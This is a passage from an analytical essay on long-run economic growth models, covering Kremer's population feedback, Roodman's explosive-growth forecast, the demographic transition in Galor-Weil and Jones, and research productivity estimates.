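| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% | 1.4 |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 0.3 |
| 1500–1700 | 425 | 0.18% | 0.4 |
| 1700–1800 | 610 | 0.39% | 0.5 |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% | 0.5 |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 | 1.03% | 0.5 |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 | 1.90% | 0.5 |

The fit is close from 1700 onwards. Before that, the number in the last column varies by a factor of more than 20. This barely affects the regression, because early growth was so slow that even an estimate ten times too low is off by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. At 0.52 percentage points of growth per billion people, a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC would have needed about 48,000 years to reach infinity. Kremer acknowledges that growth before 200 BC may have been faster than his model implies, and suggests that people were still settling new land.

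The early population figures may be unreliable. Most come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Random errors would tend to hide the pattern Kremer found, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes growth from that date look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. A more serious risk is that historians filled gaps with a theory of growth in mind. Kremer sees little sign of this in the atlas, and thinks that if McEvedy and Jones had a theory, it was one of sudden inventions followed by levelling off.

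He also repeated the regression with three other sets of estimates and got 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82. These results are only partly reassuring because, as Roodman explains, the researchers copied and adjusted each other's numbers. Even Angus Maddison, whose figures for world output are standard, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

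We also can't tell from the data whether the curve was heading for infinity at a finite date. Kremer adapted his model from one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. Doubling the population then changes the growth rate by a fixed number of percentage points, instead of multiplying it, so growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity at any finite date. Lee also explained the link between population and technology differently, following the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that crowding forces people to adopt better methods. Kremer objects that rising incomes should then have reduced people's efforts to invent, but incomes and invention rose together.

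### Five separated regions

Kremer's other test compares separate regions, so it doesn't depend on a long series of guesses. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

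By 1500, these five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars. Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

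| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | less than 0.01 | 0 | not given |

The model predicts the regions' ranks better than their population numbers. Kremer started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the research productivity that matches the Old World's population. The model then predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population. It also requires growth of 3.35 percentage points per billion people, over six times what his regression found. As in the early rows of the population table, too much growth happened too soon. Assuming 10 million people in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region reduces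 the gap, raising the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2.

The odds of 1 in 120 also assume that every order would be equally likely if population had no effect, but a large landmass has other advantages. Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did, which alone might explain why Australians never took up agriculture. The smallest places also lost skills they once had. Tasmanians, for example, once made bone tools but forgot how. A small population may well have been the reason, but Kremer's main equation covers only slow invention, not the loss of existing skills.

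I would still count the ranking in Kremer's favour, because he derived it from the theory instead of fitting it. But it consists of five observations, which are better evidence for the claim that more people meant more technology than for any particular value of ε.

### Roodman's estimate with random shocks

A smooth curve can't represent plagues or lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks to the single-variable equation. The model then produces a range of possible histories, in which a bad century early on can delay everything that follows by a thousand years. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and got an ε of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the estimates lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

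For Kremer's model to produce an ε of 0.55 with λ = 1, r has to be 0.67, about twice the modern estimate, when land's share is 0.3. When land's share is 0.1, an r of 0.22 is enough. So Roodman's result doesn't require research to have been unusually productive in the past if land's share was small.

Half the paths simulated from 2019 output reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson puts the median date for the first year of explosive growth (above 30%) at 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. The two dates are close because, with ε at 0.55, growth passes 30% only about six years before output reaches infinity.

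Roodman tested the result's robustness in several ways. Shifting the whole series down or up by historians' error margins, which run from 100% in 10,000 BC to 1% today, moves the median date to 2050 or 2043, respectively. Including data back to one million BC and every year since 1950 moves it to 2060. However, the early output figures mostly reflect population, so his fit is not independent of Kremer's. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year in 10,000 BC and, for dates before 1500 without an estimate, that income rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person falls slightly after the Black Death in his series, although historians think that European incomes rose.

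A harder test is whether the model could have predicted each period from the ones before it. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surprises. The four most recent observations, from 1990 onwards, are all low relative to the model's predictions. One surprise in 20 would be expected, but three high values in a row followed by four low ones suggest that the shocks weren't random.

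Recent growth has fallen well short of the curve. For the smooth version of the curve to reach infinity in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5%. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median date for infinity was 2031, which was 31 years away. With data up to 2019, the median date was 2047, which was still 28 years away.

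I know of no re-estimate from 2025 or 2026. A copy of Roodman's paper appeared in May 2026, but its text and figures are from June 2020. If growth stays near its recent rate, adding data from later years should again move the estimated date further into the future.

### Smooth acceleration or a few steps

We would also expect three high values in the 19th century if growth had jumped to a new level instead of rising along a curve. Davidson reports that most papers on very long-run growth favour some version of this, in which the structure of the economy changed around the industrial revolution. Hansen and Prescott's 2002 model is one example. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Davidson's report, argues for a slow step, in which growth rose gradually between about 1500 and 1900 as one economy replaced another. He thinks new ideas were not the main source of growth before that. Davidson adds that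 such an account probably needs an earlier step around 10,000 BC, when people began to farm.

The population table gives this view some support. Population grew by 0.12% a year in the last millennium BC but by only 0.04% a year in the next, even though the second period began with more than three times as many people. Defenders of smooth acceleration have to attribute this slowdown to a thousand years of bad luck. But growth was already rising between 1000 and 1700, before there were any factories, and Garfinkel's slow step can explain only the later part of that rise. Population data can't settle the dispute, because the figures for AD 1 have errors of up to 75%.

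Kremer also dislikes step models because they divide history into stagnation and growth, which places the invention of the wheel, the plough and the compass in the period of stagnation. They also rarely predict when a step will come. His own model does not rule out steps entirely, since he thinks research may have become more productive around 1800.

The dispute matters for forecasting because Roodman's date depends on a single value of ε applying throughout. If growth rose in two or three steps with different causes, a curve drawn through them doesn't measure a single feedback, and 2047 has little value as a forecast. Rapid growth would still be possible. Hanson (2000) describes the past as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last. Roodman reports that when Hanson extends the pattern, output doubles within days in the next phase. Anyone who uses the steps to argue against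 another acceleration would have to explain why no further step will occur.

Davidson thinks both accounts are partly right, because increasing returns mattered over the long run and structural changes mattered around the industrial revolution. The low values since 1990 fit his account. Kremer's and Roodman's models apply only while extra output leads to extra people, and in the richest countries output had stopped having this effect about a century earlier.

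## How population stopped following output

Between 1500 and 1820, about two thirds of the growth in Europe's output went into supporting more people and a third into making each person richer. In Western Europe between 1929 and 1990, only a fifth went into supporting more people. In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997, published in 2000), Galor and Weil try to explain this change with a single model. Kremer had assumed that parents have fewer children once they are rich enough, but Galor and Weil wanted the fall in births to follow from the choices parents make as technology improves.

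### Births and incomes after 1800

Early industrial growth strengthened the old link between output and population. According to figures cited by Galor and Weil, life expectancy at birth rose from 33 years in the 1740s to 40 in the 1840s in England, and from 25 to 40 in France. The historian Robert Fogel attributed 85% of the fall in French mortality between 1785 and 1870 to better nutrition. Higher incomes also made people more likely to marry, so birth rates rose in most of Western Europe.

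Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. In England, yearly births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the 20th century, although incomes were still rising. In British figures from Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (1998), output per hour grew by 1.2% a year between 1870 and 1913, and population by 0.9%. Between 1929 and 1989, output per hour grew almost twice as fast, at 2.3% a year, but population grew by only 0.4%. If population growth had still followed output growth as it did in 1800, population would have grown faster in the second period.

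Davidson's date of about 1880 for the loss of labour as an accumulable input refers to when birth rates began to fall. Population kept growing for decades afterwards because people were living longer. The date applies only to the countries that industrialised first. Galor (2012) describes the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates, as spreading around the world from the end of the 19th century. In poor countries, imported medicine cut death rates before incomes had risen much, and population grew faster than it ever had in Europe. Worldwide, the link between output and population weakened over about a century.

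### Why parents had fewer children

In Galor and Weil's model, adults divide their time between work and children. They care about their own consumption and about the total that their children will earn, which they can raise either by having more children or by educating them better. Each child takes up a fraction τ (tau) of a parent's time, and each unit of schooling, e, takes up a further τ_e. Let z be what a parent could earn by working full time, and x the least that a person can live on. The number of children per parent is then

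n = (1 − x/z)/(τ + τ_e e) when income is low, and

n = γ/(τ + τ_e e) when income is high,

where γ (gamma) is the largest fraction of their time that parents want to spend on children. Each child has only one parent in this model, so population is constant when n = 1.

Suppose that x = 1, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.15, and that nobody goes to school. A parent who could earn 1.18 has to work 85% of the time to survive, and the other 15% is enough to raise one child. If potential income rises to 1.25, the parent can spend 20% of the time on children and has 1.33 of them, so population grows by a third each generation. Above 1.25, income no longer affects the number of children. A higher wage lets parents afford more children but also raises the cost of the time each child takes, and in this model the two effects cancel. If schooling then takes another 5% of a parent's time for each child, the number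 of children per parent, n, falls back to 1.

In this model, schooling lowers fertility, and faster technical change raises the demand for schooling. Galor and Weil take this second idea from the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents when farming methods stay the same for generations. But when methods change quickly, that knowledge goes out of date, and people who can work out how to use new methods have an advantage. Below some rate of technical progress, parents provide no schooling, and above it they provide more as progress gets faster. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born between 1801 and 1805 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. During India's Green Revolution, when farmers adopted new crop varieties, the return to schooling rose and more children enrolled.

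In Galor and Weil's equations, the positive effect of income on fertility disappears but does not become negative, whereas economists often describe the demographic transition as a reversal in which income began to lower fertility. Rich countries have low fertility because fast technical progress leads parents to have fewer children and give them more schooling. Under either description, extra output no longer leads to extra people, so labor is no longer an accumulable input.

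Income itself eventually reduces births in Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, the working paper for the 2001 model that has the same threshold as Kremer's. Parents here don't think about education. They choose between consumption and children, and the birth rate B is

B = B0 + [h(y − x)^q / w]^p.

In this equation y is consumption per person, x is again the subsistence level, w is the wage, and B0 is the birth rate that people approach as they become very rich. The other letters are positive constants, and q is less than 1. Near subsistence, a small rise in the wage causes a large percentage rise in y − x, the consumption left after subsistence, so people can afford more children. For rich people subsistence is a trivial expense, so y − x grows only in line with the wage. Since q is below 1, the fraction then falls as the wage rises. People have fewer children because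 an hour of work now buys more consumption, while an hour with children produces no more children than before.

Births peak when y = x/(1 − q). Jones sets x at $50 a year in 1990 prices and estimates q at 0.81, which puts the peak at about $270, roughly what people consume when the simulation starts in 25,000 BC. Higher income therefore raises fertility over almost no range, and population growth speeds up mainly because deaths fall faster than births. Population growth doesn't peak until income is in the thousands of dollars. The early peak in births doesn't match Western Europe, where birth rates rose until the 1870s, when average world income was already around $950. The feedback from output to population depends only on births minus deaths, which the model fits better. But Jones estimated three parameters from six data points, three of them rough guesses.

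There are other explanations for the fall in births. Women's wages rose relative to men's, which increased the income a family gave up by having children. Parents may also have come to rely less on their children for support. Hansen and Prescott suggest that factories and offices drew women out of household work. Falling mortality is a less convincing explanation on its own, because death rates had been falling for about a century before fertility began to fall, and birth rates were rising for much of that time.

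Later studies support one part of Galor and Weil's account. In 2010, Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann found a trade-off between fertility and education before the demographic transition, and in 2017 Alan Fernihough found one during it. These findings don't show what started the decline in fertility, because the trade-off would exist whether parents were responding to faster technical change, to women's wages or to a new public school. The cause matters for the future because the theories predict different outcomes if technical progress slows down. In Galor and Weil's model, schooling becomes less valuable and parents have more children again, while in Jones's model fertility stays low because incomes are still high.

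### How growth develops in the two models

Galor and Weil divide history into three regimes. In the first, the Malthusian regime, population is small, technology improves slowly, and parents don't pay for schooling. Better technology leads to more people instead of higher living standards. But technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated, so progress accelerates very gradually as the population grows. Eventually it is fast enough to make schooling worthwhile. Educated people invent more, which makes schooling even more valuable, and the economy permanently leaves its old equilibrium.

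In the second regime, the Post-Malthusian, parents are still poor enough that they have more children when they earn more. At first this effect outweighs the cost of schooling, so population growth and technical progress speed up together. Once incomes are far enough above subsistence, only the schooling effect remains, and population growth falls. Galor and Weil call this last stage the Modern Growth regime.

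The growth rate in the last regime depends on how population changes, which the model doesn't predict. If population levels off, schooling and technical progress settle at constant rates and growth is exponential. If population keeps rising, growth keeps speeding up, and if it falls, growth slows down. Exponential growth with a constant population requires the same knife-edge assumption as Romer's model, that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). Galor and Weil mention an alternative in which technical progress depends on the growth of population instead of its size. This version has the stabilising feedback between growth and family size described earlier.

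The takeoff also depends on the hard-to-check assumption that schooling became more valuable because technology was changing faster. If schooling instead became more valuable because technology was more advanced, growth would take off even with a constant population, so a model with no population feedback could produce a similar sequence of events. Galor and Weil prefer their version partly because some early industrial machines reduced the need for skill.

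Jones's economy also accelerates until population growth falls. His main simulation has λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and a land share of one third. These values imply r = 1.5, and Kremer's formula, ε = λ − cβ, then gives 0.58 for the period when population follows output. (Roodman's estimate from world output was 0.55.)

In the long run, growth per person equals (r − c)n, where n is the population growth rate of a very rich society. Growth can be exponential if n stays positive, but Jones sets n to zero by assuming that birth and death rates both approach zero. Output is then proportional to technology, and the growth rate of technology falls as ideas get harder to find, so ε = −β = −0.5. Growth slows forever while income rises without limit, as in the subexponential example in the first section.

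This slowdown takes a long time. In the simulation, consumption per person grows by 2.1% a year in the 21st century, 2.0% in the 22nd, when population has almost stopped growing, and 1.0% in the 23rd. Growth stays high for so long because a population of over 25 billion is doing research and has not yet used up the easier discoveries. The dates are not reliable, since population growth peaks in 2025 in the simulation but actually peaked in 1968. The delay is more believable, because the speed of technical progress depends on the number of researchers, and losing the link from output to population doesn't reduce that number. So steady growth for a century after 1880 doesn't mean the loss of this link was harmless.

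### Escaping land while losing population

The role of land changed too. Hansen and Prescott's revised model, published in 2002, describes an economy that can make the same good in two ways. Farms use capital, labour and land, with exponents of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Factories use only capital and labour, with exponents of 0.4 and 0.6. Both technologies improve at fixed rates that don't depend on population or research.

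At first factories would lose money, so everybody farms. Population absorbs every improvement in farming, which keeps the wage w and the rental cost of capital ρ (rho) constant. The first factory becomes profitable when factory technology exceeds

(ρ/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6,

which is the cost of making one unit of output when factory technology equals 1. The right-hand side is constant as long as everybody farms, so if factory technology keeps improving, it has to pass this level eventually. Less than 1% of labour and capital is left in farming after about three generations. Output per person then grows at about 2% a year. This final growth is exponential because Hansen and Prescott assume a constant rate of technical progress.

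The model's weakest assumption is that factory technology improves by about 1.2% a year for generations before anyone opens a factory. Hansen and Prescott also take the behaviour of population from historical data. Population growth in the model rises until living standards have doubled, then declines until living standards reach 18 times their original level, but the paper does not explain why it declines.

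In a model with both farms and factories, living standards can rise before fertility falls. On a farm, more people means less land for each. A factory owner can hire more workers and build more machines, and as long as the two grow together, output per worker doesn't fall. American farmland became much less important to the economy as its value fell from 88% of yearly output in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

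To see how this affects the shape of growth, let technology respond to research with r = 0.32, the estimate for the modern United States. Hansen and Prescott's exponents then give these sums, where a sum above 1 means that growth accelerates:

| Does population respond to output? | Farms | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.32 = 1.02 | 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.32 = 1.32 |
| No, but output can buy research | 0.1 + 0.32 = 0.42 | 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72 |
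| No, and people do the research | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Moving from farms to factories adds 0.3 to the sum, because capital, which the economy can accumulate, takes over the share of land, which it can't. Losing population as an input that can be accumulated subtracts 0.6, or 0.92 if people do the research. The second change is two or three times as large as the first. An economy that goes through both ends up with a sum well below 1.

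Factories spread in Britain from about 1800, but fertility began to fall only in the 1870s. For two or three generations, the economy was becoming less dependent on land while rising output still increased the population. The sum was moving from 1.02 towards 1.32, which with λ = 1 raises ε from 0.02 to 0.24. An economy growing at 1% a year would reach infinite output in 5,100 years with the first value and 410 with the second. This may help explain why world output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was so far above the predictions Roodman's model made from earlier data. His model uses a single ε for all of history, and ε was probably at its highest in the 19th century.

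### Did ideas become too hard to find?

A rival explanation for the end of acceleration is that inventors may have used up the easier discoveries by about 1900, so that r fell too low for growth to keep speeding up. One way to compare this with the explanation based on births is to ask what would have happened if research had become harder but population had kept responding to output, and then what would have happened if population had stopped responding but research had not become harder.

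In the first case, growth accelerates as long as r is larger than land's share of output, c. If farmland earned 5% of its value in rent each year, its share of American output was only about 4% in 1870. Land in cities and mines would add to this, but even if the total was 10%, r would have had to fall below 0.1 to stop growth from accelerating. The modern estimate of r is about 0.3. Harder research alone would have stopped the acceleration only in an economy that depended much more on land, such as one where c was one third, Kremer's high estimate.

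The size of the effect is less favourable to the demographic explanation. If output was growing at 2% a year in 1880, Roodman's long-run ε of 0.55 implies that it would have reached infinity in 1971. If r were instead 0.32 and population still responded to output, ε would be 0.18 and growth would have reached only about 4% a year by 2020. World output actually grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, partly because poor countries were catching up. A fall in research returns to 0.32 could therefore have made acceleration hard to notice without ending it. But it isn't clear that returns fell that far, because Roodman's two estimates of past returns, 1.25 and 0.43, are far apart.

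Jones's model is an example of the second case. Its r of 1.5 is almost five times the modern estimate, so research gets harder much more slowly in the model than it seems to today. Growth still fades once population levels off, because people do the research. If output could buy research without employing more people, growth would have kept accelerating under only the higher of Roodman's two estimates. But the version with human researchers is more accurate for the decades around 1900.

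The comparison supports Davidson's view that the demographic transition ended the acceleration in growth, but only for readers who already accept that population caused it. In Hansen and Prescott's model, growth rises while workers move from farms to factories and stops rising when the move is complete. If the move began around 1800 and took three generations of 35 years, it ended shortly after 1900, about when growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating. In the model, neither births nor research returns cause the acceleration to end.

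Jones's results also allow for another cause. In his simulation, the world produces 29 times as many new ideas per year in the 20th century as it did on average between 1500 and 1900. The larger population accounts for a factor of 2.8 and earlier discoveries for 1.6. The remaining factor of 6.3 comes from a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors, which Jones attributes to better property rights. A rising share can speed up growth only temporarily because it can't exceed 100%, so the acceleration would eventually have ended even if families had stayed large. However, Jones did not measure this share. He set it at 5% for the 20th century and chose the earlier values to make the simulation match historical population, so the factor of 6.3 includes anything else that made research more productive.

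Of these explanations, the demographic one has the best direct evidence. Parish and census records show births falling as incomes rose, whereas the fall in research returns and the rise in inventors' share are inferred from growth itself. The records establish that the feedback was lost, but not how much of the earlier acceleration had come from population.

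## Exponential and slower growth when labour no longer responds to output

After 1900, output per person in the richest countries kept growing at about 2% a year. With r = 0.32 and a labour force growing at 1% a year, the steady-growth formula for an economy with human researchers predicts only 0.31%. Most of the difference arises because the number of researchers grew much faster than the labour force.

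### More researchers, no more growth

In Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones pointed out in 1995 that this prediction had failed. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950, yet productivity was growing no faster. He kept most of Romer's model but assumed that ideas get harder to find, so that β is above zero. The growth rate then stays constant only while the number of researchers keeps rising.

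*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates how far growth per researcher has fallen in the United States. It divides research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers to get an equivalent number of researchers. It measures growth in technology by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't explain. Between the 1930s and the early 21st century, the equivalent number of researchers rose 23-fold, or by 4.3% a year. In Romer's model, that would have raised growth from 2% to 46%. Productivity growth actually fell by almost half, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41.

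With λ = 1, growth per researcher equals θA^(−β). Technology rose by a factor of about 3.3 over the period, and 3.3^3.1 is about 41, so β is 3.1 and r is 0.32. We can't determine λ from the data, but this matters little for r. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) pairs a λ of 0.75 with a β of about 2, which makes r 0.375.

If the number of researchers grows at 4.3% a year and r is 0.32, technology grows at about 1.4%. With the exponents used so far and a labour force growing at 1%, output per person then grows at 1.8%, close to the actual figure. The match isn't independent evidence for the model, because r comes from the same data. But the calculation shows how much growth depended on the number of researchers growing faster than the labour force. If both had grown at 1%, growth in output per person would have been 1.5 percentage points lower.

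Estimates for single technologies can be very different from those for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 20 times in those decades, while the research needed for each doubling doubled only about four times, so β for chip density is about 0.2 and r is about 5. This is consistent with the economy-wide estimate because doubling chip density doesn't double what the economy can produce. Only the economy-wide r fits the production function used here, where doubling A doubles output.

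### Have ideas become harder to find?

The estimate treats all researchers as equally good. If firms hire the most gifted people first, each new group of researchers will be less productive than the last, even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. Ekerdt and Wu argue in a 2024 paper that this explains much of the measured decline in research productivity, and that the effect is temporary. If they are right, effective research has grown more slowly than the number of researchers, and r is higher than 0.32.

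The estimate also compares American research with American productivity, although American firms use ideas from other countries too. Counting foreign researchers would raise r if their number grew more slowly than the number of American researchers, and lower it if their number grew faster. The pattern does not seem to be specific to the United States. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, mentioned in Nintil's review of the debate, applied the same method to China and Germany and found similar declines.

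The estimate combines how well research produces ideas with how well those ideas raise output. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate the two by matching patents to all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, so the puzzle remains, but patents per dollar of research rose. Among publicly traded firms, which earlier studies often relied on, patents per dollar fell, although measures that count only influential patents rose even there.

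The effect of additional research spending on patenting also increased. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% later received about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. Sales per worker grew faster at firms whose stock of patents grew faster, and this link did not weaken. The part of growth in sales per worker that a firm's own patents don't predict declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas.

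These findings weaken the case that scarcer ideas alone explain the decline, but they don't provide a new value of r. A patent does not represent a fixed amount of technology. If it did, rising patents per researcher would mean that β was below 1 and r above 1 (with λ = 1), and research growing at 4.3% a year would eventually have made technology grow faster than 4.3% a year, which did not happen. For forecasting growth, r has to include every step from research to output, so weaker spillovers between firms would lower it just as scarcer ideas would. The cause does affect whether r will stay the same, because scarcer ideas would be permanent, while governments could reverse a decline caused by regulation or a lack of competition.

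### Growth from rising shares

The number of researchers can grow faster than the labour force only if a rising fraction of workers does research. At the rates above, this fraction grows by 3.3% a year. If it began at 1%, every worker would be a researcher after 140 years.

Schooling has a similar limit. Suppose an extra year of school makes a worker 7% more productive. If average schooling rises by a year every 14 years, output per person grows by an additional 0.5% a year. After 140 years, people would leave education ten years later than they do now. A constant length of schooling can't sustain this growth, because each generation has to learn from the beginning. Jones points out that 16 years of school could produce ever more skilled people only if the returns to education rose from one generation to the next, and studies of individual earnings haven't found this.

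In another paper from 2022, Jones breaks down the sources of US growth per person since the 1950s, which totals 2 percentage points a year. About 0.7 points come from the rising share of people and money in research, and about 0.5 from schooling. Better use of talent, for instance when law firms and hospitals stopped turning women away, contributes 0.3, and a rising share of people in work contributes 0.2. These sources are all temporary and add up to 1.7 points, the figure that For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights. The remaining 0.3 comes from population growth, and in the model this part can continue for as long as the population keeps growing.

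The split depends on the model. Nobody observes the contribution of research directly, so Jones calculates it from an estimate of r. The schooling figure is more reliable because it is based on the wages of people with different amounts of education. Temporary sources of growth can also last a long time. Many talented people in China and India have never had the chance to do research, and the same was true of most women until recently.

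Economists asked to forecast growth don't seem to expect its temporary sources to run out soon. In a survey Davidson reports, their average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year. But they saw 20th-century growth rates in the survey before answering, and most did not specialise in such long forecasts.

### A constant number of people

Now suppose that population stops growing and the shares of people in work and in research stay constant. Labour and land are then fixed, so output depends only on technology and capital. As growth slows down, investment does little more than replace worn-out machines. This means that sY is close to δK, and capital is proportional to output. Substituting this into Y = A K^a gives

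Y^(1−a) ∝ A, and therefore Y ∝ A^(1/(1−a)).

If people do the research, R is constant and g_A is proportional to A^(−β). A^β then rises by the same amount every year, so technology is eventually proportional to t^(1/β), where t is time. With β = 3.1 and a = 0.3,

Y ∝ t^(1/(3.1 × 0.7)) = t^0.46.

If output buys the research, R is proportional to Y. Since A is proportional to Y^0.7, the growth rate is proportional to Y × Y^(−3.1 × 0.7), or Y^(−1.17). This is the single-variable equation with ε = −1.17, and its solution is eventually

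Y ∝ t^(1/1.17) = t^0.85.

In both cases output rises without limit, but slowly. With human researchers, output doubles each time t becomes 4.5 times as large. If growth starts at 2%, it halves within 23 years, and output after a century is only 2.2 times its original level. With purchased research and the same starting rate, growth takes 43 years to halve, and output after a century is 2.8 times its original level. Steady 2% growth would multiply output by more than seven over the same century. Growth slows much faster here than in Jones's simulation from the previous section, where β was only 0.5 and growth therefore held up long after population had levelled off.

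The exponents also depend on machines wearing out. If machines lasted forever, the economy could keep adding to them, and output with human researchers would grow as t^0.89 instead of t^0.46.

### Between exponential growth and stagnation

Groth and colleagues call such paths "regular growth". On these paths, the growth rate falls at a percentage rate proportional to the growth rate itself. Their damping coefficient (−ε in the single-variable equation) ranges from 0, for exponential growth, to infinity, for stagnation. In the example it is 1.17 with purchased research and 2.17 with human researchers. Both exceed 1, so output increases by a smaller amount each year.

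Groth and colleagues quote Alwyn Young as an example of how economists confuse such paths with stagnation. Young wrote in 1998 that development "grinds to a halt" without strong enough knowledge spillovers. This doesn't follow from the ideas equation, in which a constant number of researchers always keeps making some progress.

Growth may still stop because of people's choices. Suppose that 1% of the workforce does research and raises technology by 1% a year. Moving another 1% of the workforce into research for a year then raises output permanently by 1%. At a discount rate of 2% a year, this gain is worth half a year's output, while the lost labour reduces output that year by 0.6%. But the gain shrinks as ideas get harder to find. With β = 3.1, it no longer makes up for the loss once technology reaches about 4.2 times its present level. A society that acts on this calculation will then stop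 doing research, and growth will end even though the population is constant.

Groth and colleagues find the same outcome in Jones's 1995 model whenever a planner discounts the future at a constant rate. If the planner gives future generations the same weight as the present one, research continues and regular growth results. Growth also continues, whatever the discount rate, when ideas are a by-product of ordinary work, because nobody has to give up production to get them. Whether output reaches a ceiling when population is constant therefore depends on how much progress comes from paid research and how much from people getting better at their jobs.

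### Does productivity grow by addition?

Thomas Philippon argued in his 2022 paper *Additive Growth* that productivity has never grown exponentially over long periods. He found that constant yearly increments describe productivity in the post-war United States, and in many other rich countries, better than constant percentage growth. In Groth and colleagues' terms, technology itself has a damping coefficient of 1. With capital proportional to output and a = 0.3, output per person would then follow t^1.43. Its growth rate would fall, but its yearly increase would keep getting larger.

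Philippon's straight line is a much better prospect than t^0.46 because it describes decades in which the number of researchers was rising quickly. If the extra researchers were needed to keep the yearly additions to technology constant, those additions will shrink once the number of researchers levels off, as it eventually would with a constant population.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions how Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity in their working paper, finding no obvious reason to measure progress in percentages. If each idea adds a fixed amount to productivity, as in the additive view, the percentage gain from each idea shrinks as the economy gets richer, even if ideas are no harder to find. But this explains only part of the decline in measured research productivity. Productivity growth fell to 0.56 times its original rate while technology rose to 3.3 times its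 original level, so the yearly addition became about 1.8 times as large. The number of researchers rose to 23 times its original level, so the addition per researcher fell by a factor of about 12.

There is also some evidence against linear growth. Fort and colleagues take the growing effect of research spending on patents as an indirect sign that ideas don't accumulate at a constant pace. This evidence is weak, because productivity can grow at a constant pace while the number of patents changes.

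### A shrinking population

In most rich countries women have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population constant without immigration. The UN figures that Jones used in 2022 put fertility at 1.7 children per woman in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, but the UN's 2024 estimate for China is about 1.0. The 2024 projections show world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and falling only slightly by 2100, so a constant world population is a reasonable approximation for much of this century. Shrinkage becomes important after 2100, although the countries that do most of the research will start shrinking earlier.

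If population falls by a fraction η (eta) each year, the amount of research still to come is finite. At 1% a year, all future researchers together will do only as much work as today's researchers would do in 100 years. Jones shows that technology then approaches a ceiling,

A* = A0 (1 + βg0/(λη))^(1/β),

where A0 is today's technology and g0 its growth rate. With λ = 1, the ceiling is simply the level that a constant population would reach after 1/η years.

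Jones leaves out capital and land, so income per person rises in line with technology. If income per person grows at 1% today and population falls by 1% a year, income per person will never be more than 60% to 90% higher than now. Jones says technology takes between 85 and 133 years to get halfway to the ceiling, but his formula gives those figures for a population falling by 0.5% a year. At 1%, it takes 49 to 73 years. If ideas don't get harder to find, as Romer assumes, the ceiling rises to 2.7 times today's income. So the dispute about β affects how rich people can become, but not whether there is a limit. Buying research with output doesn't remove the limit either, because total output eventually falls along with the population.

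Income falls only if something else goes wrong, such as knowledge being lost. Jones notes that declining civilisations have lost fundamental ideas, although modern information storage may prevent this. If a fixed fraction of technology disappeared every year, a shrinking population would eventually discover too little to replace what was lost.

The next table compares these cases, assuming that income growth starts at 2% and that β = 3.1, λ = 1 and a = 0.3. The calculations include capital but not the extra land per person that a smaller population would have.

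| Population and research | Income per person after 100 years | Growth by then | Long-run income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, output buys research | ×2.8 | 0.6% | Rises without limit |
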